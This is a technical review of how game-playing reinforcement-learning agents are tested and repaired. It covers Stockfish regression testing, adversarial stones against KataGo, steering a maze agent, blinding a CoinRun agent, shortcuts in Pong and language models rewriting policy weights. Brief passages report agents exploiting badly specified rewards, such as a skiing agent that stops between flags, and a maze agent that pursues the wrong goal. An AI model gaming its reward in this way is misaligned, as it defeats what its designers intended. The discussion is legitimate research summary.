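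They also get more information from each game than the calculation assumes. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that the project's testing system analyses games in pairs. The engines play each opening twice and swap colours, so an opening that favours White helps both equally. In Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240121-1149* (2024), 30,000 paired games gave a difference of −0.53 ± 2.0 Elo. The margin of error would be ±2.8 if the same games were treated as independent. Pairing therefore roughly halves the number of games needed to detect a 5-Elo loss, from 19,000 to about 10,000.

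### Tests that stop when the evidence is strong enough

Most engine developers use the results so far to decide when to stop a test, rather than fixing the number of games in advance. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* describes the method that virtually all top engines use. The tester chooses two possible Elo differences, $e_0$ and $e_1$, and tracks $\Lambda$, the logarithm of how many times more probable the results are under $e_1$ than under $e_0$. With error rates of 5%, the test stops in favour of $e_1$ when $\Lambda$ reaches $\ln(0.95/0.05)\approx 2.94$, and in favour of $e_0$ when it reaches −2.94.

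To check that a change does no harm, Stockfish uses bounds of −1.75 and 0.25 normalized Elo. Normalized Elo divides the score difference by the random variation in the results, so that a test's expected length does not depend on the draw rate. In the 30,000-game test, −0.53 ordinary Elo was −1.03 normalized Elo, so −1.75 corresponds to a loss of roughly 0.9 ordinary Elo.

For small differences, after $N$ games with a measured normalized difference $\hat e$,

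$$\Lambda\approx\frac{N\,(e_1-e_0)}{347^2}\left(\hat e-\frac{e_0+e_1}{2}\right)$$

where 347 is $800/\ln 10$. The evidence accumulates slowly when $\hat e$ is close to the midpoint, −0.75. One test from April 2025, listed in the forum thread *Stockfish* (2025), took 485,004 games for this reason. The measured −0.18 Elo is about −0.38 normalized, and the formula gives a $\Lambda$ of about 3, in line with the recorded 2.94. The change passed, although its measured effect was slightly negative. A pass is therefore good evidence against a loss of more than about one Elo point, but it does not prove that there was no loss.

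New Stockfish networks also go through such tests at short and long thinking times, according to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*. In February 2026, a network that omitted one type of input passed after 33,664 games at the short thinking time and 46,896 at the long one, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026). A research group without Stockfish's volunteer computers can choose wider limits. For engines outside the top 200, the suggested limits in the Chessprogramming Wiki are −10 and 0, though a pass then rules out only larger losses.

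Even a very long match can miss damage that is rare but serious. Suppose a repair makes a chess engine misplay one type of endgame that arises once in 200 games, losing half a point each time. The average loss is 0.0025 points per game, or 1.7 Elo, which would take about 157,000 independent games to detect. A test on 200 endgames of that type would be enough to reveal it. An opponent who knew about the weakness could aim for that endgame in every game, making the average loss much larger.

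### What zero regressions can establish

If a test finds no regressions at all, the true rate can still be above zero. With a regression rate of $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent positions is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 positions without a regression, the regression rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, the repair would cause about two mistakes every five games for an agent that makes 40 moves per game. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take 30,000 positions without a regression.

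The positions also have to be independent. If an agent treats all eight rotations and reflections of a Sokoban design alike, Bush and colleagues' 200 levels count as only 25 independent tests, and the limit after a perfect result is 11% instead of 1.5%.

### Building the related set

A related position should be different enough to test the repair but similar enough that the right move is clear. Lan, Zhang and colleagues create such positions in Go by adding one or two meaningless stones to a real game (*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*). A stone counts as meaningless if the win probability after playing it is within 10 percentage points of the win probability after passing. They place the stones inside territory that already belongs to one of the players, where people can easily see that the stones achieve nothing.

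Lan and colleagues use KataGo with 800 rounds of search as an examiner to check that changing the board leaves the win probability nearly unchanged. The examiner could also misjudge the changed board, so they make it consider the best move from the original board. That move must still be good after the change, and the agent's new move must be bad on both boards. Someone much weaker than the agent can then verify the mistake by comparing the two moves.

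Three amateur players checked this on 100 examples. They quickly recognised the added stones as meaningless in 90% of the examples, and in the rest after longer thought. They confirmed all the mistakes made by networks without search. The mistakes made with search were subtler, and the players confirmed only 70% of them.

The method found mistakes in most games, but that does not mean the agents misplay most positions, because an attack succeeds if it finds one bad position in a whole game, often after trying thousands. The collected positions are failures of the old network. A repaired network could play all of them correctly and still fail when different stones are added, so one has to repeat the search against the repaired network.

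Lan and colleagues also noticed that KataGo's network relies too much on which move came last, which may explain the failures. When they averaged its move probabilities over two orders of the recent moves, the attack's success rate fell from 84% to 58% of games with one added stone and from 100% to 89% with two. This small repair is based on a diagnosis, but measuring its damage to the rest of play would also require a match or a set of unrelated positions.

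Adding harmless material is harder in chess, where one extra pawn can change the result or the best move. But the rules guarantee that some changes are safe. For example, if neither side can castle any more, reflecting the board from left to right leaves the result the same and reflects the best move. The related set also needs positions where a small change makes the usual move wrong, like Jenner and colleagues' altered puzzles.

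A related set of checks can also test an agent's predictions. *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues) studies an agent for a two-player strategy game in which each side buys troops to destroy the other's bases. The agent searches two steps ahead but uses a learned model to predict the results, so the positions in its search tree can be impossible. Lam and colleagues check these positions against three kinds of rules. Some apply to a single state (no troops without a building that produces them), some to a change of state (a base never regains health), and some to symmetry (swapping the two lanes of the map should swap the predictions).

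The agent won 80% to 90% of its games, but in a single game that it lost, 26,540 of its 103,520 predicted changes increased the health of one enemy base. These predictions may not have caused the loss, but the win rate didn't reveal them. A developer could count such violations before and after a repair without knowing the best move in any position.

The checklist can contain mistakes. Seven graduate students who were new to the game wrote 126 rules, of which 98 were correct, 12 described what usually happens and 16 were wrong. Rules about changes of state are mostly unnecessary for AlphaZero-style agents because their search uses the real rules of the game. Symmetry rules are still useful for testing the network's evaluations.

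### Testing with and without tree search

Tree search can hide a regression in the network or turn a small change in the network into a different move. Lan and colleagues attacked KataGo with different amounts of search on 19 games from AlphaGo Zero's self-play. The table gives the share of games in which they found a move that lowered the win probability by at least 50 percentage points.

| Rounds of search per move | One added stone | Two added stones |
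|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

The paper's abstract gives 58% for 50 rounds, which the detailed results report as the figure for wrong evaluations. A little search did not help, and with one added stone it seemed to make the agent easier to fool. Testing only the network alone and a large search budget would not show this, so it helps to test some budgets in between.

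Stockfish's tuning change from February 2026 lost 5.6 Elo at short thinking times but gained 3 to 4 at very long ones, according to results in Next Chess Move. In May 2026 the developers withdrew another change after discovering that the code they had adopted passed the long test for harm but not the short one. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1641* (2026), the two tests cited in its favour had been for different versions of the code. Each version of a repaired network also needs its own tests, because a result for one set of edited weights is weak evidence about a slightly different set.

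Search also makes it harder to tell what a network has learned. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Teaches Style*, separated the effects of search and learning in Go and Gomoku, a game of five in a row. They trained some AlphaZero-style agents with an aid that directs the search towards urgent moves, such as blocking an opponent who is about to win. They tested agents trained with and without the aid, switching it on or off during the tests. The ordinary search, with 32 rounds per move, stayed on throughout. The table shows how often the agents found a necessary defence.

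| Training | Aid during the test | Gomoku | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without aid | Off | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| With aid | Off | 26.3% | 33.8% |
| Without aid | On | 100% | 99.4% |
| With aid | On | 100% | 99.6% |

Training with the aid improved Gomoku defence by only 12.6 percentage points when Li and colleagues switched the aid off for testing. Comparing only the first and last rows would put the improvement at 86 points. In Go, the corresponding figures were 33.2 and 99 points. The agents were very weak (the Go agents had trained on only about 1,300 games), so the proportions may not hold for strong ones. But the design would suit any repair that involves temporary help, such as a steering vector applied during further training and later removed.

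The part that the network had learned was also narrow. In a separate Gomoku test, the agent trained with the aid did 17.3 points better on defences of familiar types than the agent trained without it, but only 1.3 points better on new arrangements. The test used a single training run, but the result is a good reason to include unfamiliar arrangements in the related set.

The Gomoku results also show that a small divergence in move probabilities can accompany a large change in play. Training with the aid raised the network's total probability for correct urgent moves only from 2.5% to 3.4%, yet the agent found almost twice as many defences. Li and colleagues think that the search amplified small differences between the leading moves. It could also amplify the side effects of a repair.

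### Exact answers and engine estimates

The counts of fixes and regressions depend on knowing which moves are correct, which is certain only in some positions. Chess tablebases contain the exact result of every position with at most seven pieces, and a solver can prove who wins on a small Hex board or whether a Sokoban level is still solvable after a push. In these cases, a move is correct if it preserves the best achievable result, and often several moves do.

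Exact tablebase results are less suitable for judging the value head. It is trained to predict the results of self-play, so if the agent often loses a drawn endgame, a value below zero is a good prediction even though the correct result is a draw. Comparing the errors before and after the repair still helps, but part of each error comes from the agent's weakness at playing out the position. Tests on seven-piece endgames also can't detect damage to the middlegame, where most sacrifices happen.

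The best available way to evaluate most chess and Go positions is to give a stronger engine plenty of time, but its evaluations are still estimates. Stockfish 19 is up to 44 Elo stronger than Stockfish 18, which means an expected score of up to 56% against it. Stockfish 18 would have been a natural choice for evaluating positions, yet it evidently still made mistakes that its successor could exploit.

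A tester can limit the effect of such mistakes by counting a move as wrong only if it lowers the evaluation by a clear margin, as Lan and colleagues do, and by discarding positions where two unrelated engines disagree. An engine related to the repaired agent is a poor judge because it may misjudge the same positions. Li and colleagues used a judge that was separate from the aid under test and accepted every correct defence, including those the aid would not have suggested.

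The judge should spend most of its time on positions where the old and new agents choose different moves, since only these can contain fixes or regressions. If the agents differ in 600 of 10,000 positions, the judge can spend nearly seventeen times as long on each as it could if it examined all 10,000.

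## Edits to maze, platform, Pong and four-in-a-row agents

Researchers have diagnosed several smaller agents and then changed their behaviour. The best-documented cases involve a maze, a platform game, Pong and four-in-a-row. Only the platform-game study measured side effects nearly as carefully as a repair requires, but its edits were meant to make the agent worse.

### A maze agent with two goals

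*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million weights that moves through a maze to reach a piece of cheese. Another group had trained it on mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right 5-by-5 corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes ignores it and heads for the corner. Of the five causes of a bad move, this is pursuing the wrong goal.

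To see when this happens, they collected about 5,200 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at some square, which they call the *decision square*. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. Straight-line distance wouldn't matter to an agent that simply took the fastest route to the cheese, because it can't walk through walls. This agent seems more likely to go to cheese that is close in a straight line, even when the walk is long.

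The network has a layer about halfway through with 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels and found 11 with high activations at the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. This changed the agent's preferred action at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

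A broader measurement in the paper's appendix gives weaker support. Across all open squares in 30 mazes, the replacement changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the cheese was in a random place and 0.88% when it was in the same place. The channels apparently carry quite a lot of other information, which an edit would also disturb.

### Redirecting the agent and hiding the cheese

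The simplest edit sets one activation in one of these channels to +5.5, at the point on the grid that corresponds to a chosen square. The agent then often walks to that square and ignores the real cheese. To measure this for every square of a maze, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and computed

$$P=\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

where $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability of taking the next step of the shortest route and $t$ is the number of steps. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These figures sound better than they are. An agent with a probability of 0.695 at each of ten steps walks the whole route without a pause or a wrong turn only 2.6% of the time, although it may still arrive later. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must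 track the cheese too.

The edits also worked less well the further the chosen square was from the agent's usual route, which runs from the bottom left to the top right. This is partly because the unedited agent rarely goes to remote squares either. The edits still raised the score above the unedited agent's at every distance. They seem to add an attraction to the chosen square without removing the attraction to the corner.

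The other kind of edit uses a *cheese vector*, the difference between the layer's activations with the cheese in the maze and without it:

$$\mathbf{v}=\mathbf{z}_{\text{cheese}}-\mathbf{z}_{\text{no cheese}}$$

Subtracting this vector while the agent ran made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision squares of 100 mazes. Adding it had no effect. Mini and colleagues also made a vector for the top-right corner, by comparing each maze with a version in which the agent could get further into the corner. Adding that vector drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

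The agent's error is going to the corner and ignoring the cheese. Both edits that worked make this error more likely, and both edits that should have corrected it failed, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to repair the agent.

The cheese vector may have failed as a repair because it seems to encode "there is cheese here" rather than how strongly cheese attracts the agent. If so, adding it to a maze where the network has already detected the cheese would supply no new information. Subtracting the vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of where it was in the first.

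Building the vector into the network as a constant would make the subtraction permanent, but the agent would then ignore cheese in only one part of the maze. The tests also focus on whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner, so they do not show how often an edited agent still finishes ordinary mazes.

More varied training looks like a better repair. Among the networks Mini and colleagues examined, those trained with the cheese in a 1-by-1 or 2-by-2 corner region never went after cheese outside the top-right 5-by-5 corner, but those trained with larger regions sometimes did. It isn't clear how far the findings about these networks' internals extend to other agents. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later study of an agent that collects coloured keys, calls replication in other environments and architectures the most critical target for future work.

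### Blinding a platform-game agent to hazards

In CoinRun, the player runs and jumps through a randomly generated level to collect a coin at the end, avoiding enemies, lava and stationary buzzsaws. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a network that fails fewer than one level in a hundred. They estimated how much each activation in a middle layer raised or lowered the network's value output, then looked for groups of channels that tended to affect it together. Several groups corresponded to objects, such as buzzsaws, coins or enemies moving left.

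Each group gives a direction $\mathbf{v}$ in the layer's activations. To blind the agent to an object, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

$$P=I-\frac{\mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^\top}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying activations by $P$ removes their component along $\mathbf{v}$ and leaves the rest unchanged, so the next layer no longer receives what that direction encodes. In this network $\mathbf{v}$ was nearly a single channel, and the edit amounted to deleting the weights that read from it. This is a lasting weight edit, unlike the changes to the maze agent.

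Hilton and colleagues tested each version on 10,000 levels and counted the failures by the object that the agent hit.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

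The buzzsaw edit was very selective. Failures from other causes fell from 0.36% to 0.29% of levels. With 10,000 levels per agent, the data are hard to reconcile with an increase of more than about 0.1 percentage points. However, the test counts only lost levels, so it would not detect whether the edit had made the agent slower or more hesitant.

The other edit was less selective, since collisions with enemies moving right became eight times as common. Hilton and colleagues point out that enemies can change direction. An agent that overlooks an enemy moving left may be too close to escape when the enemy turns round.

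Neither edit fully removed the ability it targeted. When buzzsaws were made invisible, the original agent hit them in 32.20% of levels, so the edit caused only about 39% of the extra failures that making them invisible did. By repeating the procedure, Hilton and colleagues could raise this to around 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network must have other ways to detect buzzsaws, just as the maze network has other ways to track cheese.

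### Why damage is easier to show than repair

Hilton and colleagues leave open whether editing can improve agents as well as degrade them. One difficulty is that their original agent hit buzzsaws in only 37 of 10,000 levels, so an edit could prevent at most 37 of these failures but could cause thousands more. By the usual approximation, testing each agent on about 60 levels gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.37% to 12.76%. Detecting a halving of the original rate with the same probability would take roughly 12,700 levels per agent.

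Damaging an agent also requires much less knowledge than improving it. Deleting the buzzsaw channel hurts the agent however later layers use it. Improving the agent requires knowing why it still hits a few buzzsaws when the channel is working, and the cause may have nothing to do with the channel. In one failure that Hilton and colleagues analysed, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air, and the buzzsaw came back into view too late. The network receives one image at a time and has no memory, so it had no information about where the buzzsaw was while it was hidden. A repair would probably have to add memory.

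Even when the faulty feature is known, removing it can be far worse than leaving it alone. In one level, the network wrongly detected the crouching agent itself as a buzzsaw. The value output dropped from 94% to 85% for a single step, but the agent's behaviour was unaffected. The buzzsaw edit would probably reduce such false detections, but the agent would lose an extra 12% of its levels. A repair would have to separate false detections from true ones, which is difficult because both produce activation in the same direction.

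The method may also be least useful for agents that often fail on new levels, which need it most. Hilton and colleagues trained other copies on limited numbers of levels and had two researchers judge how many of eight features in each copy made sense. Copies trained on 100 levels completed only 62% to 64% of new levels, and the researchers could interpret 4% to 53% of their features. Copies trained on 100,000 levels completed over 99% of new levels, and the researchers could interpret 70% to 96% of their features. The judgements were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues consider the link between varied training and interpretable features highly unproven.

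### A Pong agent that follows the wrong paddle

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents for nine Atari games out of concepts, rather than searching a finished network for them. In these agents, called SCoBots, one component turns the screen into a list of objects with positions and other properties. Fixed functions then compute relations between the objects, such as distances and speeds. A small network learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions from these values alone, and a final step converts it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read.

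In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse and colleagues read the rules that led their agent to move up in one position and found that it was comparing its own paddle's height with its opponent's. The opponent's paddle is programmed to follow the ball, so its height has a 99.6% correlation with the ball's. The agent could therefore play well while largely ignoring the ball.

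To check this, they hid the opponent's paddle while the opponent kept playing. Both the SCoBot and an ordinary deep network fell to the level of random play. The deep network's failure is more surprising, because maps of which parts of the screen affected its decisions had highlighted the ball and both paddles. Anyone relying on those maps would have concluded that it was playing for sensible reasons.

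They then trained a SCoBot with the opponent removed from the list of objects. The table gives average scores in ordinary Pong, where a random player scores −20.7 and a human 14.6.

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent's paddle hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 16.4 | About random |
| SCoBot with the opponent in its list | 17.2 | About random |
| SCoBot without the opponent | 17.5 | Still able to play |

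The differences in ordinary Pong are well within the variation between runs, so the correction did not measurably reduce performance there. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the opponent's paddle, because Delfosse and colleagues also removed colours and several other concepts they considered unimportant.

They describe the original fault as goal misalignment. In the classification used here, it is closer to a misjudged feature, since the agent was still trying to return the ball but relied on the wrong evidence about where the ball was. The correction lasts because the agent never has access to the opponent's position, but this also means it can't aim at a gap the opponent has left open. That hardly matters against Pong's scripted opponent, though it could matter against a person.

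The concept layer probably helped more with diagnosing the problem than with fixing it. Someone who knows that the paddle is the problem could also paint it out of the images and retrain an ordinary deep network. Delfosse and colleagues expect deep agents to be able to play without the paddle.

### What it costs to design for inspection

Someone has to supply the concepts, and the list is too limited for some games. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the agent would need concepts that describe a maze. Delfosse and colleagues also read the objects almost perfectly from the game's memory instead of detecting them on the screen. When they simulated a poorer detector, which missed 5% of objects and misplaced the others by a few pixels, a version of the agents without the decision tree learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo.

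SCoBots took 7.5 hours to train on average and the deep networks took 10.8, although a SCoBot with the full list of concepts could take longer than a deep network in games with many objects.

Removing concepts can also harm an agent's performance. In Boxing, the average score fell from 97.1 to 69.0 after Delfosse and colleagues removed the concepts they thought the agent didn't need. These included the objects' previous positions, speeds and velocities, so the agent had almost no information left about movement. The researchers misjudged which concepts mattered even though they could name every one they removed.

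The named concepts also make it easy to write extra rewards. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb up to a captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. An added reward for getting closer to the joey corrected the designers' badly specified goal, and the agent completed the level. In an earlier version of the paper, Delfosse and colleagues rewarded an agent in a skiing game for approaching the flags it was meant to pass between. It learned to stop between them, so they had to add a reward for speed.

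An inspectable agent can still have shortcuts that nobody has removed. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on about 30 altered versions of 17 Atari games, most of them simpler than the originals. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent, which should make the game no harder for a player who watches the ball. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop in performance among the agent types, but it was still 20%. Similar altered games would be a good way to test whether a repaired agent still makes related errors.

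### Missed wins in four-in-a-row

Four-in-a-row is a two-player game in which each side tries to place four pieces in a line. In *Limitations In Planning Ability In AlphaZero*, Lin, Lake and Ma (2024) trained AlphaZero-style agents on it. The eight best agents were on average 90 Elo points stronger than the best human player in the comparison. The researchers then gave the agents 92 puzzles in which the player to move can force a win within five moves. The agents missed the win in 45% of them, sometimes because they blocked the opponent instead of building their own threats.

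Probes detected a representation of three pieces in a row in the four-in-a-row network, but not one of two in a row, which human players use. Lin, Lake and Ma therefore took an evaluation function from a model of human play, with features for connected and unconnected pairs of pieces, and added it to the network's policy and value outputs. This improved puzzle accuracy by 13%.

They do not specify whether the 13% is a relative improvement or a gain in percentage points. Accuracy would have risen from 55% to about 62% (about 7 more puzzles) if it is relative, and to 68% (about 12 more) if it is in percentage points. They also don't count the regressions.

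They don't report how well the agents played after the change, and the 90-point lead was measured on the original agents. A bonus for pairs of pieces could make an agent build threats when it should block, which would help in puzzles where attacking is always right but hurt in ordinary games. A match between the old and new versions would have tested this.

The improvement also doesn't confirm the diagnosis. The probes may have missed the pairs, and an extra evaluation function might have helped for some other reason. One could check by adding a function based only on three in a row, which the network already represents. If that helped just as much, the missing pairs would be a poor explanation. Lin, Lake and Ma don't compare the change with further training on similar puzzles, or state how much search the agents used. With more search, the original agents might have found many of the missed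 wins.

### Changes inside the network and at its edges

The table compares the four cases. The CoinRun edits did not aim to correct an error, so they have no cause to report.

| Agent | Cause of the error | Does the change last? | Does it generalise? | Other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Wrong goal in some mazes | Only while someone applies it | The cheese vector works within about two squares, and redirection weakens away from the usual route | Little measured |
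| CoinRun | None (deliberate damage) | Yes, in the weights | Yes, to randomly generated levels, but the blindness is partial | Intact after the buzzsaw edit, less so after the enemy edit |
| Pong | Reliance on the opponent's paddle | Yes, after retraining without that input | Yes, to games with the paddle hidden | No loss in ordinary Pong |
| Four-in-a-row | Possibly a missing feature | Yes, while the added function stays attached | Tested only on one set of puzzles | Playing strength not reported |

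Researchers edited the maze and CoinRun networks internally after training, and the clearest effects were harmful or merely sent the agent somewhere else. The improvements in Pong and four-in-a-row came from changing the network's inputs or outputs. Internal plan edits did improve the Sokoban agent, but only in levels where someone had worked out what to edit.

Redundancy may explain part of this difference. The edits to the maze and CoinRun agents missed other parts of the network that tracked the same object. Removing the paddle from the Pong agent's inputs hid it from the whole network, so nobody had to find the computations that used it. But this only works if the agent doesn't need the feature at all.

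## Language models that diagnose and rewrite policy weights

In the edits described so far, people found the faults and worked out the changes. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2 November 2026) reported that a language model could do both. The researchers, from MIT's computer science laboratory CSAIL, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of other networks and asked it what the networks did, how to repair them, or what weights a new network should have. They use the term *weight-space programming* for having a general-purpose language model read and change weights directly, without gradient descent.

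The evidence is only weeks old, comes from preprints and blog posts, and mostly concerns networks far smaller than Leela's.

### A stalled car and some games

The clearest repair in the original report involves a simulated car that has to back up before it can jump a ramp. The trained policy drove into the ramp and stalled. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) notes that the car failed all 256 test episodes before the edit. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) reports that Astra then changed 3.5% of the network's 171,664 weights in a single reply, after which the car succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. The measurement is solid, but it covers only one task and one edit.

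Astra also wrote networks from scratch for three MinAtar games, miniature versions of Atari games. It had each game's rules and source code but no practice games. Takehi and colleagues compared these networks with ones trained by PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives the average scores.

| Game | Written by Astra | PPO, 100 million steps | PPO, 500 million steps |
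|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 15.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 5.6 | 88.9 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 25.8 | 55.2 |

The written networks beat the shorter training in all three games, but the longer training only in Breakout.

For 9-by-9 Go, Astra wrote a network of about 1.5 million weights. Without practice games, the network won 54% to 55% of its games against each of two small PPO networks, and 26% to 43% against a PPO network of its own size. Astra could then revise the weights between batches of practice games. After 50 batches, the network won 81% to 84% of its games against the small networks and 70% to 79% against the equal-sized one. None of the players used search. Maier points out that Takehi and colleagues did not test the network against any established Go engine.

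Maier also explains that Astra wrote the networks by first designing a program, such as one that computes where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, and then expressing the program as weights. This is impressive, but correcting a network whose weights came from training requires a different skill.

### Repair or replacement

Kundu repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 5.5 on newly trained networks, setting the grading rules in advance and making three to five attempts per network in most tests. Two of the networks needed repair. In MountainCar, where the car is too weak to drive straight up a hill and has to rock back and forth to gain speed, one network never reached the flag. In LunarLander, the other hovered instead of landing. Claude's edits raised the success rate from 0% to 100% in MountainCar and from 0% to 85.6% in LunarLander, over 1,024 episodes each.

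Every edited network implemented a textbook controller. For MountainCar, the best-known controller pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. An edit that builds this rule into the network removes the target error without correcting anything the network had learned. Such an edit is closer to replacing the policy than repairing it, although most of the old weights may remain.

Replacement is fine if the only goal is for the car to reach the flag, but it requires a known controller that is at least as good as the trained network would be after a repair. It also means these experiments can't show whether an edit damages behavior that already worked, because the original policy never succeeded. One could test for replacement by setting the unedited weights to zero. If the car still reached the flag, the old policy was contributing nothing.

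Further training may also undo a replacement. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) describes networks written by language models as programs in network form, and finds that a single standard PPO update can remove most of such a network's success. An engineer who edits an agent and then resumes training might lose the correction almost immediately.

In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), language models wrote the weights of a new controller, a network that steers a real tractor. The paper cites a study in which researchers debugged a robot policy in simulation.

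A successful edit is also weak evidence of a correct diagnosis. Astra and Claude each improved Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeats itself until it runs out of space. Astra traced the repetition to one direction in the activations and removed that direction from two layers, which raised the score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Claude changed the output stage and raised the score from 6.7% to as much as 58.1%. Part of Claude's edit only made the choice of words more random, and Kundu found that this part alone raised the score to between 20.9% and 22.1%. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a model may find a helpful edit by search rather than by understanding the network. Evaluators have to score the diagnosis separately to tell which happened.

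### Planted faults with exact answers

Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, did this by planting faults in networks that play a repeated game. In each round, the agent and its opponent each choose one of two actions, and a table $A$ gives the agent's payoff. The opponent belongs to one of several types. One type is tit-for-tat, which copies the agent's last action. The agent doesn't know which type it faces. Crayton defines the value of a policy $\pi$ as its average payoff, with each round weighted by the chance that the game gets that far:

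$$V(\pi)=(1-\delta)\sum_{t\ge 0}\delta^t\sum_i p_i\,A[a_{i,t},\,o_{i,t}]$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of type $i$, $a_{i,t}$ and $o_{i,t}$ are the actions of the agent and that opponent in round $t$, and $\delta=0.9$ is the probability that the game continues after each round. Every type follows a finite set of rules, so the agent can be in only finitely many states of knowledge about its opponent. The best achievable value, $V^*$, can therefore be computed exactly. A patched network counts as repaired only if its value is within $10^{-9}$ of $V^*$, so a policy can't pass because of lucky results in a sample of games.

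Each network has 1,218 weights, including those of 32 hidden units that carry its memory from one round to the next. To plant a fault, Crayton changed the action that an optimal network plays in one state of its memory. The change moved one hidden unit's contribution from one action to the other, altering two output weights. Crayton used only faults that lowered the network's value by at least a tenth of the difference between $V^*$ and the value of always playing the better single action.

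The repairer was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a mid-size open model. It received the weights and a description of the opponents, and could not use tools or run the network. In a single reply, it had to give a patch and the shortest sequence of opponent actions after which the network plays wrongly. Crayton gave it each of six faulty networks three times. The totals in the paper imply the following split.

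| | Located the fault | Did not locate it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the network | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Did not repair it | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 5 | 13 | 18 |

Crayton also writes that no reply with a wrong diagnosis repaired the network. That conflicts with these totals unless the two replies in the top middle cell contained no diagnosis.

The model repaired two of the five networks whose fault it located and two of the other thirteen. The sample is too small to show that a correct diagnosis helps, though one would expect it to. If diagnosis made no difference, two or more of the 18 replies would both locate the fault and repair the network about 30% of the time. This calculation treats the replies as independent, although each fault appears three times. The overall repair rate was 22%, with a 95% interval from 9% to 45%.

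Fifteen of the 18 replies did no harm. Crayton describes two patches that made the network play worse. Both changed the right two weights but set them to bad values. The remaining case is probably an unreadable reply, which the scoring counts as a failure. So most of the failed patches were useless rather than damaging. An engineer who computed the new value before accepting a patch would have rejected the two bad ones.

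### Why the patches failed

The median patch changed only one weight, and Crayton considers this the main reason for the failures. The prompt's wording, that the network was "changed in one output", may have implied that one weight was enough. When Crayton reworded it to say that the network plays the wrong action in one state, the median rose to two weights. But the number of repairs fell from four to two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

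The number of weights can't be the whole explanation, because with two actions a single weight is enough. If the network plays the action with the higher score, its choice depends only on the sign of

$$\sum_j (u_j-w_j)\,h_j+b$$

where $h_j$ is the activation of hidden unit $j$, $u_j$ and $w_j$ are its output weights for the two actions, and $b$ is a constant. Suppose the fault changes one unit's weights from $(5,0)$ to $(0,5)$. The difference $u_j-w_j$ goes from 5 to −5. Changing only the first weight, from 0 to 10, brings the difference back to 5 and restores every decision the network used to make. Setting only the second weight to 0 brings the difference to 0, and the unit then has no influence on the choice. A patch to one weight can therefore succeed or fail depending on the number, which fits Crayton's other remark that choosing the values is the hard part.

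All four successful patches under the original wording changed one weight. Crayton says they reached a different optimal policy instead of undoing the fault. Patch size doesn't establish this, for the reason just given, but comparing the networks' actions would. If the policies differ, the patches still removed the target error, since any optimal policy is acceptable. However, two policies equally good against the listed opponents could perform very differently against an unlisted one.

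The model was much better at reading networks than at repairing them. In 34 of 36 replies, it correctly gave the network's action after each of fifteen histories, and in 62 of 66 it recovered all the rules that the network follows. It could also work out what the network should do, since its new policies were optimal in all 20 cases when it stated them as rules and a program converted the rules into weights. When it had to write every weight itself, 13 of 20 were optimal.

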